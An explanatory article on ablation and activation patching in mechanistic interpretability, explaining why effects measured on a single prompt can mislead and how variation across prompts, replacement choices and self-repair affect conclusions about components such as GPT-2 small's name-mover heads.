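# Why ablation results from a single prompt can mislead, and how to test them on varied prompts

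## What ablation measures

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher removes the part's output or replaces it with something else, runs the network again and measures how the network's final output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, and researchers often apply it to language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Each experiment measures the change on particular prompts under a particular replacement, but people usually draw wider claims from it, such as that a certain part of the model handles names or compares dates. A result from one or two prompts may not support such a claim.

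### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computing of its own. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. In each layer, attention heads work in parallel to move information between token positions, then an MLP block, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the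 vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

The outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks are added together, so a researcher can replace one contribution and leave the others in place. A component is anything that can be replaced this way, whether an attention head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or an edge (the connection that carries one part's output to a particular later part). Researchers have done much of this work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

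### One ablation, step by step

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied in *Interpretability in the Wild* how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

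Suppose a researcher wants to know what head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) does on the apple sentence. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a "name mover", which attends from the end of the sentence to an earlier name and copies that name towards the output. The experiment below uses invented numbers.

1. Run the model on the prompt. "Mary" gets a logit of 16.1 and "John" 12.5, a difference of 3.6.
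2. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt, a matched sentence with a different right answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". Save the output of head 9.9.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of head 9.9 with the saved one. Earlier layers compute what they computed before. Later layers work from the altered residual stream.
4. Read off the logits again. "Mary" now gets 15.4 and "John" 13.0, a difference of 2.4. The ablation has lowered the logit difference by 1.2.

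Because the later layers recompute in the third step, the measured change includes their response to the ablation. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. A small change therefore shows that the model can perform about as well without the component on that prompt, but the component may still have been contributing before it was removed.

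Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure effects by the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. Logits depend roughly linearly on the residual stream, so a head that adds 1 to the difference adds about 1 whatever the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The subtraction also cancels the effect of any component that favours both names equally, such as one that only makes a name of some kind more likely. The difference may shrink because the logit for "Mary" fell or because the logit for "John" rose, so it's worth checking the two separately.

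### What goes in the component's place

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. It needs no second prompt, and it shows what the model would do if the component added nothing. But the component may never output zero in normal use. Later layers may rely on its usual output as a fixed offset, and zeroing removes that offset along with the information the output carries. Wang and colleagues found zero-ablation results noisy.

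Researchers still use zero ablation, including on newer models. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed about 5 to 10 heads at a time in two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and compared benchmark scores. In the smaller model, zeroing the heads they associated with reasoning lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem out of thirty. Zeroing a group of heads associated with trivia questions lowered the same model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. This result is hard to interpret because those heads may matter for mathematics, or zeroing them may simply break the model.

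Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the set and preserves what is constant, so the experiment measures how much the model depends on the component's prompt-specific information. The choice of reference prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes. If every reference prompt had "Mary" as its answer, the average could still carry "Mary", and ablating a name mover might do very little. If the set contained only the prompt under test, the ablation would have no effect, because the average would be the component's own output.

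Wang and colleagues faced a subtler version of this problem. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, and the model uses the repetition to work out which name to avoid. An average over IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats, so they averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also averaged separately within each template, a sentence frame with slots for names, places and objects, because the same token position can hold a subject in one frame and a conjunction in another. The result of mean ablation therefore depends on the prompts used to compute the average, even when the researcher tests it on a single sentence.

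The procedure with head 9.9 was an ablation from a counterfactual prompt, which shows whether a component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Anything the prompts share stays intact, so the choice of counterfactual determines which difference the experiment can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" exposes components that deal with the person but misses those that register only that the answer is a country. Papers also call this method activation patching, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though some authors reserve the last name for a replacement from a randomly drawn prompt.

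These replacements give different results on the same task. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson argue that a replacement can hurt a model by deleting information it needed or by "spoofing" later layers with misleading or incoherent input. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant value that damaged the model least for each component, and compared that damage with the damage from the usual methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the least possible damage was 11.1% of what zero ablation caused and 33.0% of what mean ablation caused. By their reasoning, most of the apparent importance of a typical component under zero ablation came from feeding the model a bad value. The ranking of components also changed with the method. The rank correlation with the ranking from counterfactual prompts was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.825 for mean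 ablation. These results cover one task in one small model, but they show that a claim about the importance of a component, such as head 9.9, is incomplete unless it names the replacement used.

### The effect as a formula

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect in a form that keeps all its ingredients visible. Let Y be the chosen measure (here the logit difference), e the component, x the prompt and x′ the prompt that supplies the replacement. The effect on one prompt is

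S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x).

For head 9.9 in the example, S = 2.4 − 3.6 = −1.2. Under zero ablation a constant takes the place of the value on x′, and under mean ablation the average over the reference set does. S can differ from one pair of prompts to the next, and a claim about a task needs a summary over many pairs. The average effect is the expected value of S when pairs come from a stated population D:

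average effect of e = E[S(e, x, x′)], with (x, x′) drawn from D.

If a second pair gave S = −0.2, the mean over the two would be −0.7. The expectation has no definite value unless the population is stated. The population might be everything that the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues can generate, in which case the average would not apply to sentences with a different structure.

A harmful ablation gives a negative S. To make results easier to compare, from here on we report the size of the drop, so a drop of 1.2 means S = −1.2.

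Many papers use the opposite direction. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) run the model on the counterfactual prompt, restore a component's output from the original prompt, and report how much of the logit difference returns, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer requires both heads, ablating either one removes it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat ablation from a counterfactual as a test of whether a component is necessary, and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient.

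### Circuits and faster estimates

Researchers usually go on from single components to circuits. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that someone claims carries out a behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 attention heads. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score on the original prompts and b′ is its score on the counterfactual prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit retains all of the behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the full model on the counterfactual prompts. The IOI circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, measured with a simpler ratio that subtracts no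 baseline.

A faithfulness score depends on every choice described so far. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike, so scores of 0.87 in two papers may not mean the same thing.

Researchers often compare two circuits using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The value ranges from 0, when the circuits share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. High overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can share most of its components with a well-studied one and still reproduce the behaviour poorly.

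Finding a circuit by exact ablation takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Méloux and colleagues count two model runs per edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Researchers usually use an attribution method instead, which estimates the effects of all components at once from gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a component's value changes. Multiplying it by the difference between the actual value and the replacement estimates the ablation's effect. The compute needed then grows with the number of prompts alone, rather than with prompts times components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains.

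The prediction assumes that the rate stays constant across the gap, which is often false. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between exact ablation effects and estimates from the basic method, edge attribution patching (EAP). Hanna and colleagues proposed a variant, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the original and counterfactual inputs (they use five). It found more faithful circuits on many of their tasks. Both methods still only estimate S, so variation in their scores across prompts reflects both real differences in the effect and approximation error.

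### The recurring tasks

In this literature, a task is a set of prompts that people regard as posing the same problem. Four tasks recur, and they are simple partly because GPT-2 small has to be able to do them. Most of the evidence on how ablation effects vary comes from models between the size of GPT-2 small and about 8 billion parameters, so it may not carry over to the far larger models now in use.

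| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | A typical counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Mary | "Mary gave" in place of "John gave" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | any number from 42 to 99 | a start year of 1701 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, have, or another plural verb | The key on the cabinet |
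| Entity binding | The red box holds the coin and the blue box holds the ring. The coin is in the box that is | red | the coin and the ring change places |

Entity binding is the task of tracking which property belongs to which thing when a text mentions several things. The box sentence is one example, and the wording varies a lot between versions of the task.

The logit difference suits IOI, which has one right name and one obvious wrong one. Greater-than has many right answers, so researchers usually subtract the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues use a difference of probabilities, while Méloux and colleagues use a difference of logits. A drop of 0.3 in one cannot be compared with a drop of 0.3 in the other.

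## What one prompt can and cannot show

In the worked example, replacing the output of head 9.9 lowered the logit difference on the apple sentence by 1.2. A researcher could report that result as any of four claims, each applying to a wider range of text than the one before.

1. **The prompt claim.** Head 9.9 matters when GPT-2 small completes this sentence, given this replacement.
2. **The template claim.** It matters for sentences of the form "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to".
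3. **The task claim.** It matters for indirect object identification, whatever the wording.
4. **The model claim.** It matters to GPT-2 small in general, for example as a head that copies names.

The ablation completely settles the prompt claim, but no broader one. Once the researcher has fixed the prompt, the replacement and the measure, the calculation is deterministic, so a second run gives 1.2 again and there is no sampling error to estimate. The result becomes uncertain when someone extends it to prompts they haven't run.

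Extending the result from one prompt to the whole template assumes that the words in the slots make little difference, or at least that "Mary", "John" and "apple" are typical. We can't tell from a single result whether it is typical of the template.

Extending an ablation result from one prompt to the whole task assumes that the model handles differently worded sentences with the same components. People group these sentences as one task, but nothing in training requires the model to do the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that different templates tend to activate different circuits, so researchers have to test this assumption.

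The model claim also assumes that the head does the same job on text unrelated to the task. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads for everything it does, and one that copies names in this task may do something else in a recipe or a piece of code. Heimersheim and Nanda write that activation patching "does not make statements for model behaviour outside these specific distributions" of prompts.

Early patching work often probed a single sample. According to Wu and colleagues, this gave little insight into how a model handles a task as a whole, and researchers began averaging over many samples.

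### How much exact effects vary

Generalizing from one prompt to its template is riskier when the effect varies more between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by computing the exact effect of ablating each edge on each prompt, which avoids the error of gradient estimates. They then divided the standard deviation of each edge's effect across prompts by the size of its mean effect. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often about 0.5.

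An edge with a mean drop of 1.0 would then have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If its effects were normally distributed, about one prompt in three would give a drop below 0.5 or above 1.5, and about one in 44 would give no drop or an improvement. A researcher who picked one of those 1-in-44 prompts would conclude that the edge was useless.

Exact ablation of every edge takes so much computation that Méloux and colleagues computed these scores for only two tasks, IOI and greater-than, in this one small model. They caution that less constrained tasks, such as open-ended generation, may behave differently. The ratio is also for individual edges. A head sends its output along many edges, whose effects can add up or partly cancel, so the ratio for whole heads could be higher or lower.

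Gradient estimates were less consistent across prompts. With EAP, the standard deviation of an edge's score often exceeded its mean. Even if the standard deviation only equaled the mean, and the scores were normally distributed, a single prompt would give the wrong sign 16% of the time. A ranking based on one prompt therefore deserves less trust when it comes from a gradient method than when it comes from exact ablation.

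### Ranking two heads

Researchers usually want to rank components, because they build circuits from the ones with the largest effects. Suppose that over some population of prompts, ablating head A causes a mean drop of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ablating head B causes a mean drop of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Head A matters more on average, but a single prompt could still show a larger drop for B.

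If the two effects are independent and normal, the difference A − B is also normal. Its mean is 0.3 and its standard deviation is

√(0.5² + 0.35²) = 0.61.

Zero lies 0.3/0.61 = 0.49 standard deviations below that mean, so the difference is negative on about 31% of prompts. A researcher who runs only one prompt gets the order wrong nearly a third of the time and can't tell from the result when this has happened.

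Averaging over n independently drawn prompts divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n. The chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 14% with 5 prompts, 6% with 10 and 0.7% with 25. These chances depend on the gap between the two heads' mean drops. If B's mean drop were 0.9 instead, with a standard deviation still half the mean, the ranking from 25 prompts would still be wrong about 23% of the time.

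The assumption of independence is convenient but probably false, since both heads work on the same sentences. A sentence on which the model relies heavily on copying names could raise both drops together. Or the heads could share the work, so that one matters more where the other matters less. With a correlation of ρ between the two effects, the variance of the difference becomes

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

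For ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks to 0.30 and a single prompt misranks the heads 16% of the time. For ρ = −0.5, the standard deviation grows to 0.74 and the error rate rises to 34%.

The researcher can compare the heads without knowing ρ by ablating each one separately on the same prompts, subtracting B's drop from A's on each prompt, and using the mean and standard deviation of those differences. That standard deviation already reflects the correlation. Separate error bars for A and B don't, so they can overlap even when A's drop is larger than B's on every prompt.

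More prompts help only with the kind of variation that the researcher samples. Suppose all 25 prompts came from the "went to the" template, and that in some other template A's mean drop is 0.4 while B's is still 0.7. The 25 prompts would almost certainly rank A first, as would 2,500, and that ranking would be wrong for the other template. Adding prompts from one template gives a better estimate of the average effect in that template, but it doesn't show how much the effect differs in others. The 25 prompts therefore count as 25 observations for a claim about the template but only one for a claim about the task.

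### Where one prompt is enough

Sometimes an investigator only wants to know why a model gave one particular false or harmful answer, so the explanation does not need to generalise to other prompts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for a paper by a particular researcher, the model named one that the researcher had not written. The model has a default mechanism that favours declining to answer, which signals for familiar names can suppress. The study found some evidence that the researcher's familiar name had suppressed this mechanism, although the model could not correctly name one of the researcher's papers. That explanation would be useful even if no other false answer arose in the same way.

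A single prompt can also refute a universal claim. If someone asserts that GPT-2 small needs head 9.9 on every IOI sentence, one sentence on which ablating the head changes nothing would prove them wrong. That sentence would not refute a claim about the average effect. It also would not show that the head contributed nothing before the ablation, because a backup head may have compensated.

An experiment on one prompt can give good evidence that a model contains a mechanism, if the researcher correctly predicts how an intervention will change the output. That evidence holds whatever happens on other prompts, but it doesn't show how often the model uses the mechanism.

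Single prompts are a good source of hypotheses. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time, often across the whole model, to see which might be involved. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations between prompts for this work, because they make it easier to work out what each component tracks. In confirmatory work, researchers test whether a proposed circuit is faithful, which requires a wide set of prompts that varies every quantity in the hypothesis. A sweep over one pair of prompts is good exploratory work, but presenting it as confirmation is misleading.

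### Attribution graphs

The most elaborate single-prompt studies use attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It approximates the blocks' outputs using many features, which are units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, using the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

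To study one prompt, they make the substitute exact for that prompt. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output at each layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and the normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. The final output now matches the original, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

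A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives the input that determines whether it activates. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. With the default settings, this removes about nine nodes in ten and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The corrections and the frozen attention patterns come from one prompt, so the graph describes only that prompt. Another prompt requires computing both again. Ameisen and colleagues say they focus on individual prompts rather than on circuits for an entire task. They treat a graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model, because even on its own prompt the substitute could reach the same output by a different mechanism.

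One such test used a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues pushed groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual values, a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that favour naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found on a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

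This is strong evidence that the two-step route exists and influences the answer on this prompt. It doesn't show how often the model takes that route for other cities, or what the same features do on other prompts. For example, one of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only its connection with the state matters for the Dallas question, but the legal side could matter on another prompt. A description of the feature based on this prompt alone would omit the legal side.

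A single prompt can show that a model uses a mechanism, but not how often. In a study of rhyming poems, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". This one couplet showed that the model doesn't always improvise its rhymes. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the other poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

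Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs" and write that they suspect similar mechanisms operate more widely but cannot guarantee it. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The published graphs can therefore still support a claim that a mechanism exists, but they can't be counted to estimate how common it is. The researchers would also treat finding nothing dangerous in a model as only modest evidence of safety, since the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

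Other researchers can now make these graphs for popular open-weights models, using a library that Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise describes the graphs as partially revealing the steps behind a particular output.

### From one graph to many prompts

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. Someone who studied only one of these prompts could have found a feature that promotes "during" and labelled it accordingly, even though it was inactive on some of the other eleven.

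This is partly due to the transcoder. Larger transcoders tend to split a concept into narrower features, and two of these may play the same role in the underlying model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the amount of generalisation they detect as a lower bound. Failing to find the same feature on two prompts is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than failing to find the same attention head, because attention heads are part of the model itself.

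Ameisen and colleagues also tried to combine information across prompts. Part of the connection between two features is a fixed weight that doesn't depend on the prompt. These weights are misleading on their own, because two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that has no effect on real text. To address this, they multiplied each weight by the average activation of the source feature, counting only cases where the target is also active. The result resembles an average over many attribution graphs, but leaves out everything that passes through attention. This made many more connections interpretable, but for the most part they still found the global picture hard to understand.

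They had the most success with addition. The graph for 36 + 59 showed one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. They then ran the model on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. The connections among these features formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59.

The larger set also separated features that a single sum cannot distinguish. On 36 + 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and another responds to any sum ending in 5. Both are active and favour 5 as the last digit. On 37 + 58, only the second should be active. Ameisen and colleagues had confused these two kinds of feature when labelling them from examples of ordinary text, and they corrected the mistake using the full grid of sums. They could build this grid because two-digit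 addition has a short, complete list of prompts, but most language tasks have no such list, so researchers have to choose a sample.

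## Why a component's effect changes from prompt to prompt

Suppose a researcher ablates head 9.9 on two IOI sentences and finds a large effect on the first and almost none on the second. The model may have used the head only on the first. It may have used the head on both, but later components compensated for the loss on the second. Or the model may have treated both sentences alike, and the experiment missed the effect on the second because the chosen measure could barely change or because the replacement output carried the same name as the original.

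These explanations lead to different conclusions about the head. If the second sentence lacks whatever makes the head act, the model works differently on the two sentences. If the measure can't change any further, or the replacement has the same content as the original, the fault is in the experiment, and a better one would remove it. Compensation is harder to classify because the later components do respond, perhaps differently on each sentence, but to an ablation that never happens when the model runs normally.

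### The trigger is missing

If an attention head picks out a certain kind of word or phrase and the prompt contains none, the head's output has little to do with the answer, and replacing that output changes little.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in three sizes of GPT-2 in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They chose neurons in late MLP blocks that each promote one particular word, such as "as", and collected the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. They then looked for the heads that supplied each neuron's input. A head counted as active on a passage if its output matched the neuron's input weights better than the average head's did by more than two standard deviations. One head was active on "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but not on "other kinds of work, such as", even though the neuron promotes the same word in all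 three.

Neo and colleagues next zeroed single heads and recorded how far the word's probability fell. In all three models, it fell further on passages where the head was active. A test comparing the two sets of falls gave a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 for the smallest model and far lower values for the other two. But the falls were small compared with the original probabilities. They suggest that similar heads were active in the same contexts, or that backup heads compensated. Their use of probability may also have hidden part of the effect, since removing a useful head barely changes the probability when the model is already nearly certain of the word.

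Triggers can be hard to describe even when the ablation confirms them. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use that description to predict the head's activity on new passages. The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A newer model might do better, but a researcher who works out a head's trigger by reading twenty examples should expect to be wrong fairly often.

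A head can also have several triggers. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2". The researchers studied one such head in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, on 128 randomly chosen passages of ordinary text. At every position, they replaced the head's output with its average and checked whether this made the model worse at predicting the next token.

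Succession accounted for 27% of the head's benefit. Another 10% came from cases where the answer was a later item in a sequence but not the next one, 8.4% from copying an earlier token, and 8.2% from acronyms, such as writing "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The remaining 46% or so fit none of these categories. The shares depend on the method, and succession rose to 38% when Gould and colleagues counted only what the head adds directly to the output, leaving out its influence on later components.

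They also collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list. On all 64, ablating this head lowered the right answer's logit more than ablating any other head. A researcher who tested only those prompts would have seen consistent results but learned nothing about the head's effect on acronyms.

Retrieval heads are a related case in models that read long texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them by hiding one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking the model a question about it. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head's retrieval score is how often it copies from the hidden sentence while the model writes its answer, and any head that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a retrieval head. A head can therefore qualify even if it copies only some of the time, and ablating it may do very little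 on a prompt that needs no lookup.

Later work found that the test covers too few situations. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) cites evidence from Zhao and colleagues that heads chosen for copying generalise poorly from one subject area to another. It also points out that the score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage for the model to paraphrase or reason from.

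A researcher can tell without ablating anything when a prompt lacks the trigger for a head. On the unmodified run, the head attends elsewhere and its output adds little to the right answer's logit. If the researcher sorts the prompts by how active the head is and then ablates it, most of the large effects should occur on prompts where it was active. If the prompts where it was inactive also share a wording, the model may be using a different mechanism for that wording.

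### Other components make up for the loss

Consider again two heads, A and B, in a model that needs either one (A OR B) or both (A AND B) to get the right answer. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when the right name reaches the output and 0 when it doesn't. The table also includes a third case, in which each head adds 2 to the logit difference.

| Arrangement | Drop from ablating A | Drop from ablating B | Drop from ablating both | Joint drop minus the sum of the single drops |
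|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| A AND B | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| A plus B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction between the two heads. It is positive when each head can compensate for the other's ablation and negative when the heads depend on each other. Experiments that ablate only one head at a time cannot measure it.

Now suppose B is active on only some prompts. Under OR, ablating A has no effect where B is active and an effect of 4 where it isn't. Under AND, ablating A has an effect of 4 where B is active and none where it isn't, because without B the model already fails to produce the correct behaviour. In both arrangements, A's effect varies between 0 and 4 even though A does the same thing on every prompt.

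The IOI circuit contains something close to an OR. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the circuit's three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backup name movers had 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. In a pure OR the individual effects would all be zero, so these heads both contribute individually and compensate for each other when some are ablated.

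Gong and colleagues turned this into a method for finding backups. They ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for the best ranking they could make from the intact model alone. The figure was only about 40% when they first removed other trios of heads instead, using 16 trios matched to the name movers for depth and for the damage their removal caused. When they removed the name movers but held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that those heads compensate for the missing name movers.

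#### How much the model repairs

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. The idea came from Wang and colleagues' backup heads. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks, which normally push the leading answer down, pushed it down less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

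The response of the MLP blocks shows that repair can occur without another component replacing the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured repair for single heads on ordinary text by comparing each head's direct effect with the full effect of ablating it. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the correct token's logit while everything later stays fixed. The full effect includes the response of later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, later components have restored 0.3.

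For many heads in a model with 1 billion parameters, later components restored only part of the direct effect lost through ablation, on average over a million tokens. On single tokens, the restored amount varied greatly. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads in a smaller model over 5,000 tokens each. For the same head, the restored amount could be far less than the direct effect, or far more, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the size of the drop after ablation. They picked these four heads by hand, so the plots show that such variation occurs but not how common it is.

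A component's effect varies partly because different neurons compensate for its ablation on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a model with 160 million parameters and listed, for each token, the ten neurons in the last MLP block that compensated the most. No neuron was among the ten on more than 16% of the tokens.

Another reason is plain arithmetic. Just before it computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller. The factor then falls to some lower value S′, and everything left in the stream gets scaled up. If no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda's formula for the result is

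change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, ablating it on a prompt where the right token's logit is 15 changes that logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. On a prompt where the logit is 30, the change is 0.60 − 0.51 = +0.09, so the head appears to do harm even though it contributed the same 0.5 both times. The same formula applies to the logit difference, but the rescaling affects it less because it is usually much smaller than the logit itself. With a starting difference of 3.6, the rescaling restores only 0.07.

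Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as rough. Rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, S fell on every token under zero ablation and on about 91% of them when the replacement came from a random text.

#### Is it really a backup?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. They think the components that seem to compensate were already working against the ablated one, and that the ablation releases them.

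Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether a statement is true or false. One or two neurons in each model account for about half of the verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal value to their value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured what later parts of the model contributed at each step. A backup that stays inactive at first and then switches on should give a flat line followed by a rise. A part that opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength should give a straight line.

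The results were nearly linear. Lines fitted at three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). Of the 81 later parts examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the neurons carrying the verdict. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

This doesn't fit well with Gong and colleagues' description of the same circuit as having a dormant backup. But their method compares only two states, with the name movers present or absent, so it can't show whether the backup turns on abruptly or responds gradually. The newer account also suggests why repair varies so much between prompts. If opposition is proportional to the signal, the amount restored on a prompt depends on how far the ablation moved the component, and ordinary ablations move it by a different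 amount each time. However, the lines describe averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements, and we don't yet know how much of the variation between single prompts they explain or whether the rule holds beyond this one kind of task.

When later components repair the effect of an ablation, the ablated head has a large direct effect on the unmodified run, but removing it causes only a small drop. To confirm repair, a researcher can repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original outputs. If repair was hiding the effect, the drop should now be close to the direct effect. A researcher can also ablate the head together with a suspected backup. If the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops, the two compensate for each other.

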